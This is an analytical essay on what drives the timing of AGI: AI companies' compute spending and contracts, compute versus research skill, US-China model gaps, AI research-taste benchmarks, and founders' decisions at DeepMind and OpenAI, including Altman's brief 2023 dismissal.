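At several of these companies, a founder can overrule everybody else. Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have a similar class of share at Alphabet, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. At Anthropic, the founders hold a special "Class F" share. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, concludes that this share lets them largely run the company indefinitely. Together with the employees, they can also overrule the trust that Anthropic set up to oversee it.

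Amazon and Microsoft are run by hired chief executives without that kind of control, which allows a crude comparison with Google and Meta. In the third quarter of 2026, capital expenditure rose 118 percent from a year earlier at Amazon, 114 percent at Google and 80 percent at Meta. Subtracting these three companies' spending from Fitzgerald's total implies a rise of about 30 percent at Microsoft. The fastest and the slowest growth were both at companies run by hired executives. Four companies and one quarter can't settle much, but they show no sign that founder control explains whose spending grows faster.

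None of the five companies could change their combined spending by much on its own. If Amazon, the largest spender, bought nothing for a year and nobody else bought its share of the chips, the total would fall by 27 percent. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, the industry would make that up in about seven weeks. A delay of years would require most of the big spenders to stop raising their budgets at the same time.

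### The case that spending is predictable

Many economists would expect AI companies to spend about the same on compute whoever ran them. Customers pay for AI, so more compute brings more revenue. Companies lose customers to rivals if they buy too little and run out of money if they buy too much. In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows what revenue that capacity will bring, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its expectations, so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints. Another executive with the same forecasts and fear of bankruptcy might well order a similar amount.

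Anthropic's accounts fit this description. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the company's November filing that revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive compute bought at short notice. (The net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes, whose value had risen.) Anthropic now wants to replace the short-term compute with cheaper long-term contracts, as any growing business might.

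Spending has also been fairly easy to project lately. Epoch AI says the quadrupling since GPT-4 is in line with its earlier projection. In January 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend at least $640 billion that year, and by October the figure was $720–740 billion. The January total was about 12 percent too low, a small error for a sum that had nearly tripled in two years. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion between July and October, but only because other companies delivered capacity late.

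Fitzgerald also counts how often executives mention superintelligence on earnings calls. The count was zero for Amazon and for Google in October. Amazon instead predicted that its cloud revenue could grow more than 40 percent a year in 2027 and 2028. This is some evidence for the commercial account, although executives choose their words for investors and may give other reasons in private.

Anthropic is more open in its prospectus. Mowshowitz describes the core business plan there as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. The company argues that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. The wish to build extremely capable AI and the fear of competitors therefore lead to the same orders for compute, and spending data can't show which motive is responsible.

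Capital markets limit how much any founder can spend, and the limit is getting tighter. In the third quarter, every company in the table except Microsoft had negative free cash flow, meaning it spent more on equipment and buildings than its operations brought in. A company in that position has to draw down reserves, borrow or sell shares. Over the twelve months to September, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together had $62 billion of free cash flow, down from $209 billion a year earlier. On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about AI spending and partly because the chipmaker Intel had issued a poor forecast.

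Investors are still willing to pay. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November, after SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

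The commercial account seems right about ordinary years. Its weakness is that most of the revenue that would pay for these data centres doesn't exist yet, so the case for spending depends on somebody's estimate of future revenue. Founders and investors who expect AGI soon will make a higher estimate.

### Contracts as a measure of intent

Purchase contracts, leases and power agreements are probably the best public measure of how much compute a company intends to have, because cancelling an order for a data centre usually costs money, while a chief executive can announce a date for AGI at no cost. These commitments are also visible earlier than capital expenditure, because a company generally signs the contract first and pays when the supplier delivers.

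*Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) compares what three companies had promised to buy as of 30 September 2026. Alphabet had $924 billion of commitments, $213 billion of it due within a year. Its long-term supply agreements run to 2032 and some of its energy contracts to 2054. Meta had $455 billion of contracts it can't cancel, including $121 billion for 2027 and $287 billion for later years. It also had $356 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Amazon had $160 billion of agreements to acquire property and equipment, including $64 billion for 2027.

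These totals are not comparable because Alphabet counts the contractual maximum where the price or quantity can vary, while Amazon and Meta count the minimum. Amazon also leaves out ordinary orders that it could generally cancel. A forecaster can learn more from changes within one company. According to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, Alphabet's commitments including leases have passed $1 trillion, nearly eight times the total a year earlier. Its capital expenditure only doubled, from $64 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $132 billion in the same months of 2026, so a forecaster who watched only that figure would have missed most of the change in Alphabet's plans.

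Commitments are most useful for forecasting a few years ahead. Over the next twelve months, much of the compute will come from equipment that companies have already paid for. At the end of September, Alphabet had $145 billion of assets still under construction or assembly, more than it had spent in the previous nine months. Commitments for distant years mostly reflect how long buildings and power plants last. Some of Anthropic's power deals last 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, so a contract that ends in 2045 is little help in estimating how many chips will be running then.

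Even next year's spending is only partly fixed. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 than in 2026, but its firm agreements for 2027 total $64 billion, less than a third of its 2026 spending. The rest of its 2027 spending consists of orders that it could cancel or hasn't placed.

Anthropic has promised more relative to its size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that about $448 billion of the $895.4 billion falls in the period to the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. An amended filing on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion. Roughly $214 billion, or a quarter, is in contracts that either allow termination or depend on conditions that haven't yet been met. Some of the other contracts are "take-or-pay", so Anthropic may have to pay for capacity it doesn't use.

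The $70 billion due in the year to September 2027 is about four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so without further growth these contracts would take all of the company's revenue. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers have made no matching commitment and can leave at any time. Anthropic's leaders must be confident that demand will keep growing, and the contracts are better evidence of that confidence than an interview would be.

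But the contracts show that companies intend to have compute, which they can use for many things. A company that only wanted to sell more chatbot subscriptions might sign the same leases as one trying to build AGI.

### How well forecasters foresaw the spending

Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave a median forecast of $35 million for the most expensive training run by 2024. OpenAI spent an estimated $50 million training GPT-4 in 2022, and GPT-4.5 cost eleven times as much as the forecast. Even the high end of the forecasters' plausible range was only about $70 million in 2025, and they expected that figure to take more than six years to double.

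If GPT-4.5 is the right comparison and spending grows 2.5-fold a year, Cotra's $1 billion forecast was about one year early, and the tournament's, made two years after Cotra's, was more than two and a half years late. Cotra was early from the start, having expected an $80 million run by the end of 2021.

These errors matter for the date of AGI. Putting the tournament's forecasts for chips, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model moves its median from about 2050 to about 2090. Slower spending growth accounts for more of that shift than any other input.

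Cotra did better partly because she considered motives, asking how much a rich company would be willing to pay for a model that could transform the economy. The tournament's forecasters could have asked this too, since Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and GPT-3 was already evidence of what larger models could do. However, they were forecasting before ChatGPT came out and before Microsoft invested much more.

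This supports only a weak version of the intent claim, if the test is whether information about intentions reduces forecast error. Cotra reasoned about the incentives of any company with enough money. Those incentives would have been much the same under different leaders, so she didn't need to know anything about Sam Altman or any other individual.

Cotra assumed that spending would grow 1.4-fold a year after 2025. That already looks too low, since total capital expenditure at the big four is growing 1.7-fold a year.

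### Why the trend could break

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why a pattern in economic data can fail when a government relies on it, an argument now called the Lucas critique. Unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, and some governments hoped to reduce unemployment by allowing higher inflation. But the pattern depended on how much inflation workers and firms expected, and once they expected more, the benefit disappeared. Lucas advised modeling people's aims and constraints, which are more likely to stay the same when policy changes.

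The 2.5-fold growth in hardware investment reflects what executives chose to do while their companies had plenty of spare cash and their rivals were also spending more every year. If those conditions change, the old growth rate is a poor guide to what the same people will choose next.

The five companies are already running down their cash. If their $828 billion in spending grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach $32 trillion in 2030, about the size of the American economy. Even at 1.7-fold a year, it would reach almost $7 trillion. Spending growth has to slow before then unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. When it slows depends on how long lenders and shareholders are willing to fund it.

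Leaders could also decide to slow down. Fitzgerald thinks the big four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market". Several developers paused some of their work in 2026, so forecasters can no longer ignore that possibility.

Competition makes spending steadier in normal times but could make a downturn worse. If each company spends because the others do, a cut by one gives the rest a reason to cut as well. The seven-week estimate for Amazon's withdrawal assumed that no other company followed. A shared loss of confidence, or an agreement to slow down, would affect every company's budget at once. Long contracts would limit the drop in spending, since the companies have already promised to pay for much of the next few years' capacity.

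A forecaster can allow for this by estimating one date if spending keeps growing and another if it freezes. Closing the thousandfold gap in the example takes about four years if spending grows 1.7-fold a year, and five to nine if it freezes. If the forecaster sees a one-in-five chance of a freeze starting now, that uncertainty adds a standard deviation of between half a year and two years to the forecast. Being unsure by a factor of ten about how much compute AGI needs adds roughly as much.

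## How much of AI capability is explained by compute and how much by people

Companies can buy chips with money, but they need researchers and engineers to train models on them, and some teams get more out of the same hardware than others. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much that skill matters. If it matters a great deal at the frontier, a forecaster needs to know where the best people work as well as who owns the most compute.

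### Compute and skill in 809 models

The study covers 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one, Mertens and colleagues had the training compute and the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. They fitted this equation to the data:

ln(*y* ÷ (1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + remainder

Here *y* is the score corrected for lucky guesses. The left side is the log-odds of that score, which stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90 to 95 percent counts about as much as one from 50 to 68. The 0.79 means that ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50 to 69 percent.

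The period term covers methods that the whole field had adopted by a given date. The company term, or "secret sauce", covers anything that regularly gets one company higher scores than others from the same compute, such as better data or engineering. The remainder covers whatever is specific to one model, including errors in the data.

Three of the results look hard to reconcile. Compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. Company effects account for 14 to 18 percent of the differences between models. Some developers of smaller models are up to 61 times more compute-efficient than others.

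The first figure covers only the best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77 percent of the score of Llama 2 70B, the leader in 2023, and 88 percent of the score of GPT-4.5, the leader in early 2025. The second figure covers variation across all 809 models. Many of them are similar in size, and compute can't explain why two models of the same size differ, so other causes explain a larger share. Compute still explains 32 percent of this variation, about twice as much as the company that made the model does, and 47 percent remains unexplained.

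The third figure is a ratio of compute rather than a share of performance, but converting it to log-odds allows a comparison with the others. A 61-fold advantage is 1.8 factors of ten, or 1.4 points of log-odds. Compute grew about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, which is 3.7 factors of ten, or 2.9 points. Nvidia and Microsoft had the largest advantages but not the best models. OpenAI's estimated advantage over small developers is about tenfold, though the margin of error includes no advantage.

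The table breaks down the rise in the best score and the fall in the compute needed to score 15 percent, both in log-odds. The fall is measured from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which used 50 times less compute.

| Source of the change | Best model | Smallest model scoring 15 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Methods shared by the field | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company | +0.3 | +0.8 |
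| The individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Skill therefore mattered most for making existing abilities cheap, and least for reaching new ones.

The frontier result probably overstates the contribution of compute. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an outsider's estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At Cotra's price for compute, the model's estimated training cost of $400 million would buy only one twenty-fifth of that. With the lower figure, compute accounts for about 70 percent of the rise in the best score, compared with more than 100 percent in the table. The slope is also in doubt. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times the compute adds only 0.47 points, which would also lower compute's contribution to about 70 percent. The two corrections overlap, because overstating the top models' compute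 would itself flatten the slope. When Mertens and colleagues reran the analysis without the outsider's estimates, compute was still the main source of progress at the frontier.

Even after allowing for compute and release date, models from the same company differ widely in efficiency. Those at the 90th percentile are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Some of that spread comes from models built for special purposes, but it is still some evidence against the idea that talent decides the outcome. If a few gifted people were the main cause, one would expect their company's models to be more consistent.

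MMLU-Pro is an exam, so it leaves out most of what people now pay AI to do, such as writing software for hours without help. The study also excludes ten reasoning models, because training compute doesn't include the compute they use before answering. When they were included, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor. The regression also takes each company's compute as given. Somebody had to bet on scale first, and investors may give more money to the teams they think are most skilled. If so, some of the progress the regression attributes to compute is due to people.

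### The United States and China

China offers a separate test because it has many able researchers but far fewer chips than the United States. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an article for the research group Forethought, puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one, and the advantage of a leading American lab over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to one.

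The difference in capability looks much smaller than that. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. A more recent Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, puts the lag at 4 months for Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 months in 2026, although that comparison isn't between countries.

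A gap of a few months is roughly what would be expected from the compute figures, so it doesn't show that compute hardly matters. Suppose that effective compute grows tenfold a year and that Chinese labs have the same methods as American ones. A lab with 3.5 times less compute would then be log₁₀(3.5) years, or six and a half months, behind. Even a ninefold shortage would put it less than a year behind. A four-month gap corresponds to 2.2 times less effective compute, so Chinese labs have about 1.6 times more effective compute than would be expected from their hardware.

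These figures are uncertain because the size of the gap depends on the test. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) says the Stanford AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. Three months later, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on a British and American test of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Converting scores into months adds more uncertainty. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that companies release models in jumps, so the estimated lag depends on whether one compares a Chinese model with the American model just above it or just below it. scaling01 prefers to compare smooth curves.

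Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, complicates the comparison further. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Researchers usually count only the compute used to train the new model, not the original. If a Chinese lab distils an American model, some of the American compute has in effect gone into the Chinese model, so the lab looks more efficient than it is.

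Distillation helps a follower catch up but doesn't by itself take anyone past the best existing model. The measured gap therefore shows how quickly Chinese labs can follow, which may be much faster than they could advance if the American labs stopped. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the catching up is due to copying. Epoch AI thinks distillation probably helped DeepSeek come close to OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, but it doesn't think distillation is the whole explanation, because methods improve fast enough that followers would need much less compute anyway. Parrack warns that a state could make up much of the lead overnight by stealing a model's weights.

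### Where better algorithms come from

Better algorithms, which seem to depend on clever people, supply about 40 percent of the growth in effective compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that much of this share may also depend on compute.

An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern network, undid its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. With published estimates for the ones they couldn't test, such as better data, the total reduction was still less than a factor of 100.

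Most of the missing gains seem to come from two changes that save more compute the larger the model is. One was the switch from LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time, to Transformers, which process many words at once. In the experiments, a Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating both networks' trends to the size of 2023 training runs gives a 352-fold saving. The other change, known as Chinchilla scaling, was to train a network of a given size on more data, which reduced compute by a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88 percent of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

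The largest networks in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, so the result relies on a long extrapolation, across some five orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI accepts that the effect is real but doubts that it explains everything, partly because models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of the progress that forecasters credit to new ideas comes from two old ones, whose benefits grow with compute. A company that stopped buying chips would lose that growth too. This favours the longer of the two earlier estimates for a spending freeze. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests another reading, that researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they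 could look for methods that suit a fixed supply.

Data is another source of progress. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han trained small models with every combination of the network designs and public datasets typical of the years from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han think the main value of the work on designs was to keep very large training runs from breaking down, which a small experiment can't show. Large models may also be less sensitive to the quality of their data. But to the extent that progress comes from data, companies can buy it, and the leading ones already spend billions of dollars on data.

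Discoveries also take experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much compute went into the experiments behind 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, by adding up the training runs in the paper that introduced each one. About half of the innovations would have been possible on eight H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023, or with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The paper that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

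This doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, since an idea can take little compute to find and still help only at scale. But Barnett's totals understate the compute that research takes, because they leave out failed experiments, later tests of whether an idea still holds in a large model, and everything that closed labs keep secret. An OpenAI researcher who worked on GPT-4.5 has said that many ideas look good in small models and then fail in large ones. The compute needed for a typical innovation is also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, it will reach around 1,000 H100s in 2028, which is still a small part of what a leading lab owns.

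### The argument from rare insight

If one machine was enough to find the Transformer, others probably didn't miss it for lack of compute. Some researchers conclude that original thought is the scarce input. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with the AI researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that a very strong mind requires many algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through an enormous search, and in his view humans have found only a few. More chips and staff won't help much if most of the new staff vary and scale up existing ideas. On this view, the date of AGI depends on when a few unusual people have the right insights, which neither spending data nor a founder's determination would predict.

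Ilya Sutskever, who helped start the deep learning boom in 2012 and later co-founded OpenAI, holds a milder version of this view. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026. He has an interest in this being true, since his new company has raised $3 billion, far less than its largest rivals. But if he is right, the secret-sauce study has little bearing on what comes next, because all its data come from the years when scaling worked.

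Demski's main reply to Benson-Tilsen is that the labs have already changed their approach twice when the old one was reaching its limits. A model that only imitates human text can hardly do better than the text. With ChatGPT in 2022, OpenAI added training on people's judgements of the model's answers, which helped because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. In 2024 it added training on problems whose answers a computer can check, which removed the need for human judgement on those problems. Demski sees no reason for such changes to stop. He also points out that researchers who fail can try again, so they don't need a complete theory of intelligence to keep removing obstacles.

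His other argument matters more for predicting when AGI arrives. He argues that AI can speed up progress before it matches every human ability, because it only has to be good enough at AI research to take over the search for whatever is still missing. Benson-Tilsen could answer that this assumes AI can come up with the necessary ideas, which is the point in dispute.

### Research judgement as something to buy

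Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to choose good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions. Forecasters used to rely on expert opinion to judge how good AI was at this. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of it.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A separate AI, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it on one H100 and reports the results, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. The model keeps choosing new experiments until it has used 40 hours of computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, many from leading labs and universities, who worked under the same conditions. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

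The main measure is

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed ÷ computing time the model needed

with both times taken at the final score of whichever did worse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It reached the same results as the best expert attempt in less than half the computing time, and a run cost about $280 instead of $9,100. The multiplier of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that.

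The models lead the experts mostly in speed. Opus 5.5's final scores were only 1.14 times the best expert's, and by that measure progress hasn't accelerated. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied from run to run, while one leading model rarely repeated an experiment.

More compute directly improved judgement. When Jaffe and Sherburn let an older model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments, its multiplier rose from 0.58 at the lowest setting to 1.29 at the highest. Forcing it to think even longer raised the multiplier by a further 38 percent and cost 53 percent more, although that gain is within the margin of error.

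This counts against one form of the argument from rare insight. A company can now pay by the hour for AI that decides which experiment to run next, a skill that had seemed to take people years in a good lab to acquire. The results don't settle whether AI can supply the deeper ideas that Benson-Tilsen has in mind. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the final submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was missing from the existing literature. Neither did the experts' submissions, so the test can't show whether AI or the experts are better at inventing.

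It also leaves out the choice of problem, since every task came with a goal and a score. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, which is often unknown in real research, and the multipliers of two models fell by about half. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The tasks also used one chip and gave quick feedback, which is very different from a training run that takes months and can't be repeated.

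If the rest of research judgement follows, though, talent would stop being a separate term in the forecast, because a lab's supply of it would depend on its compute and the quality of its models. That would strengthen the input claim and widen the gap between rich and poor labs. The best Chinese model in the test, GLM 5.3, had a multiplier of 0.59, about a quarter of Opus 5.5's. A lab that had 3.5 times less compute and relied on the weaker model would get about 14 times less out of its experiments, unless it could use American models for its research.

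People would still decide how to split compute between research and paying customers, and what the automated researchers work on. Those decisions would matter more than they do now, because each would affect the work of what amounts to a much larger staff.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured rate of improvement into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, with Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026, the median date for superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. In the economic model by Cunningham and colleagues, the same rate makes algorithmic progress self-sustaining under most assumptions, provided that AI directs every experiment. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, that happens only under the more favourable half of the assumptions, and not at all if experiments take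 up more than about 30 percent of the budget. The late-2028 date also depends on AI improving as fast at choosing problems as at designing experiments, which nobody has yet measured.

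## What the conviction of individual founders has changed in AI

Compute explains most of the progress in the best language models, but somebody had to decide to buy it before there was much evidence that more compute would help. Founders and executives can bring AGI forward through decisions like this. They can bet on an approach that others reject, so it gets tried sooner. They can raise money before they have revenue, hire researchers whom richer companies also want, or build data centres faster than usual. They can also alarm their rivals into spending more, sometimes unintentionally.

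If one person's bet made the whole industry start raising its spending a year sooner, developers would have 2.5 times as much compute at any later date, because spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold a year. Effective compute grows tenfold a year, so by a simple estimate this would bring AGI forward by log₁₀(2.5) years, or about five months. If algorithms instead improve in proportion to physical compute, which grows fourfold a year, the gain is log₄(2.5) years, or about eight months. The gain is less than a year because chips would have improved on the same schedule anyway.

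Gwern made much the same point without the arithmetic in his 2022 *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. He thought the wrong person in the wrong job could keep a particular model from being built, but that such delays "can be made up for later" as long as hardware keeps improving.

### DeepMind, and OpenAI as a reaction to it

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. At the time, everyone who truly believed in deep learning could have fit in a moderate-sized conference room, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Google bought the company in 2014 for $400–500 million, according to 新智元's *诺奖得主Hassabis，也要走了* (2026), a Chinese article. Before the sale, Google's Larry Page told Hassabis he could either spend the best years of his career gathering resources on Google's scale, or use Google's resources and start the real work at once, according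 to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which retells the conversation from Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis.

The sale probably saved DeepMind years of fundraising, though nobody can say how much sooner AGI will arrive because of it. DeepMind's effect on other people is easier to document. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was almost definitely no. If it was going to happen anyway, he wanted "someone other than Google to do it first", and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' correspondence released mainly through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman. Altman therefore took the arrival of AGI for granted when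 he made the case for starting OpenAI, and hoped to change who would build it.

Altman and Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI. Musk told them to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. By OpenAI's account, the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, about a seventh of the announced sum in total. DeepMind's running costs were around $250 million in 2016 alone, not counting compute.

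Musk saw OpenAI's launch announcement mainly as a way to attract talent. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team. OpenAI had offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year. The next day it added $100,000 and asked each researcher to personally promise to ignore other offers. One of them, Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook and joined OpenAI anyway. These researchers would give up a lot of money to work on a project they believed in, but not an unlimited amount. By early 2018, Brockman was writing that when OpenAI lost people, pay was almost the only reason.

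### The bet on scaling

OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever came to put more weight on compute between 2016 and 2017. In February 2016 he told Elon Musk that AI lacked key ideas, that top people produce such ideas, and that large clusters of chips matter less. Several groups then learned to run one experiment on hundreds of chips at once. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that researchers would find the right algorithms once they had enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in seven to ten days. He wanted to go from 600 chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, had about 100,000.

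His conviction came from evidence that others could also see. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, wrote in January 2018 that compute would be necessary and "possibly even sufficient" to reach AGI. He concluded that OpenAI could not compete with Google and should attach itself to Tesla, because he saw no other way to get capital on Google's scale within a decade.

Musk stopped funding OpenAI in September 2017, after Sutskever and Brockman objected that his plan for a for-profit company could give him sole control of AGI. He later wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he left the board in February 2018. OpenAI had lost its most famous backer, but Microsoft invested $1 billion the following year, so Musk's departure can't have delayed the work by much more than a year.

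Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 that nobody else had been willing to fund OpenAI, GeekWire reports, but in a March 2018 email Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk, told Musk that four or five large companies were interested in investing. Microsoft was also a defendant in Musk's lawsuit, which the jury rejected (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), so it had a reason to stress the risk it took. But Nadella did divert scarce compute from Microsoft's own AI teams to OpenAI, because the company couldn't build two supercomputers. He called the decision a "one-way door".

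In May 2020, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a model 117 times larger than GPT-2, which had come out a year earlier. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* argued that OpenAI's richer competitors had the means to do this but lacked "the courage of their convictions". By OpenAI's estimate, GPT-3 took only twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind had trained to play the board game Go, so DeepMind could have trained something like GPT-3 years earlier. Gwern thought DeepMind expected to reach AGI by reproducing the brain one module at a time, with a new algorithm for each, and that Google Brain was too interested in near-term products.

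Gwern was inferring other people's beliefs from what they published. He also gives a reason other than courage for OpenAI's bet, which is that OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach and so had nothing to lose by trying another. An economist who didn't know who ran OpenAI might still have predicted that a small lab with few other options would make that bet.

The bet put OpenAI between five months and two years ahead. In October 2020, 152 days after GPT-3, no other organisation had trained a comparable model even a tenth as large. By May 2022 several had built their own, and both DeepMind and Google Brain had made scaling a priority. If the whole industry's spending would have come two years later without the bet, the calculation above implies that OpenAI brought AGI forward by 10 to 16 months. Two years is a generous assumption, because rivals might have turned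 to scaling sooner on their own, though they might also have taken longer without GPT-3 to copy.

### The alarm that nobody planned

In 2022 Gwern predicted that the technology giants would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their most powerful models directly. He later called this his most important wrong prediction. ChatGPT came out that November, and its popularity frightened the companies into dropping their caution. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged Google Brain with DeepMind and told the combined lab to build a competitor, which became Gemini. The merger also set back other research by ending DeepMind's work on Gato, a single model that could chat, play games and control a robot arm.

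This may be the largest effect any AI company has had on its rivals, and by Gwern's account nobody inside or outside OpenAI predicted it. Even someone who knew everything about Altman's intentions in the autumn of 2022 would not have predicted it. Knowing that OpenAI was willing to release its models to the public, while Google was not, would have helped a little.

### Five days in November 2023

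OpenAI's board, which had the legal power to remove Altman, dismissed him without warning on 17 November 2023. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with it (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Sutskever, who sat on the board, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The dismissal is about as close as the industry has come to an experiment on how much depends on one leader.

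OpenAI's employees prepared to quit together. By the next day, California Insider reports, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella had the company's lawyers drawing up papers for a new company for them. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged in court that he had offered to pay up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft, but denied demanding Altman's return. The offer was more than twice the $13 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Altman was back as OpenAI's chief executive after five days.

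The board's failure shows that Altman had a strong hold on the staff and the main investor, but it is much weaker evidence that the work depended on him. Nadella told a magazine that Microsoft had "all the IP rights and all the capability", though The American Bazaar reports that he testified he had said this to reassure customers. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would probably have resumed the same research after some weeks or months, on computers that Microsoft already owned. They were choosing where to build AGI and under whom. They also had money at stake, since many held a share in OpenAI's future profits.

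After removing Sam Altman, OpenAI's board made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive, but she did not hold the job long enough to show whether the company would have moved more slowly under someone else.

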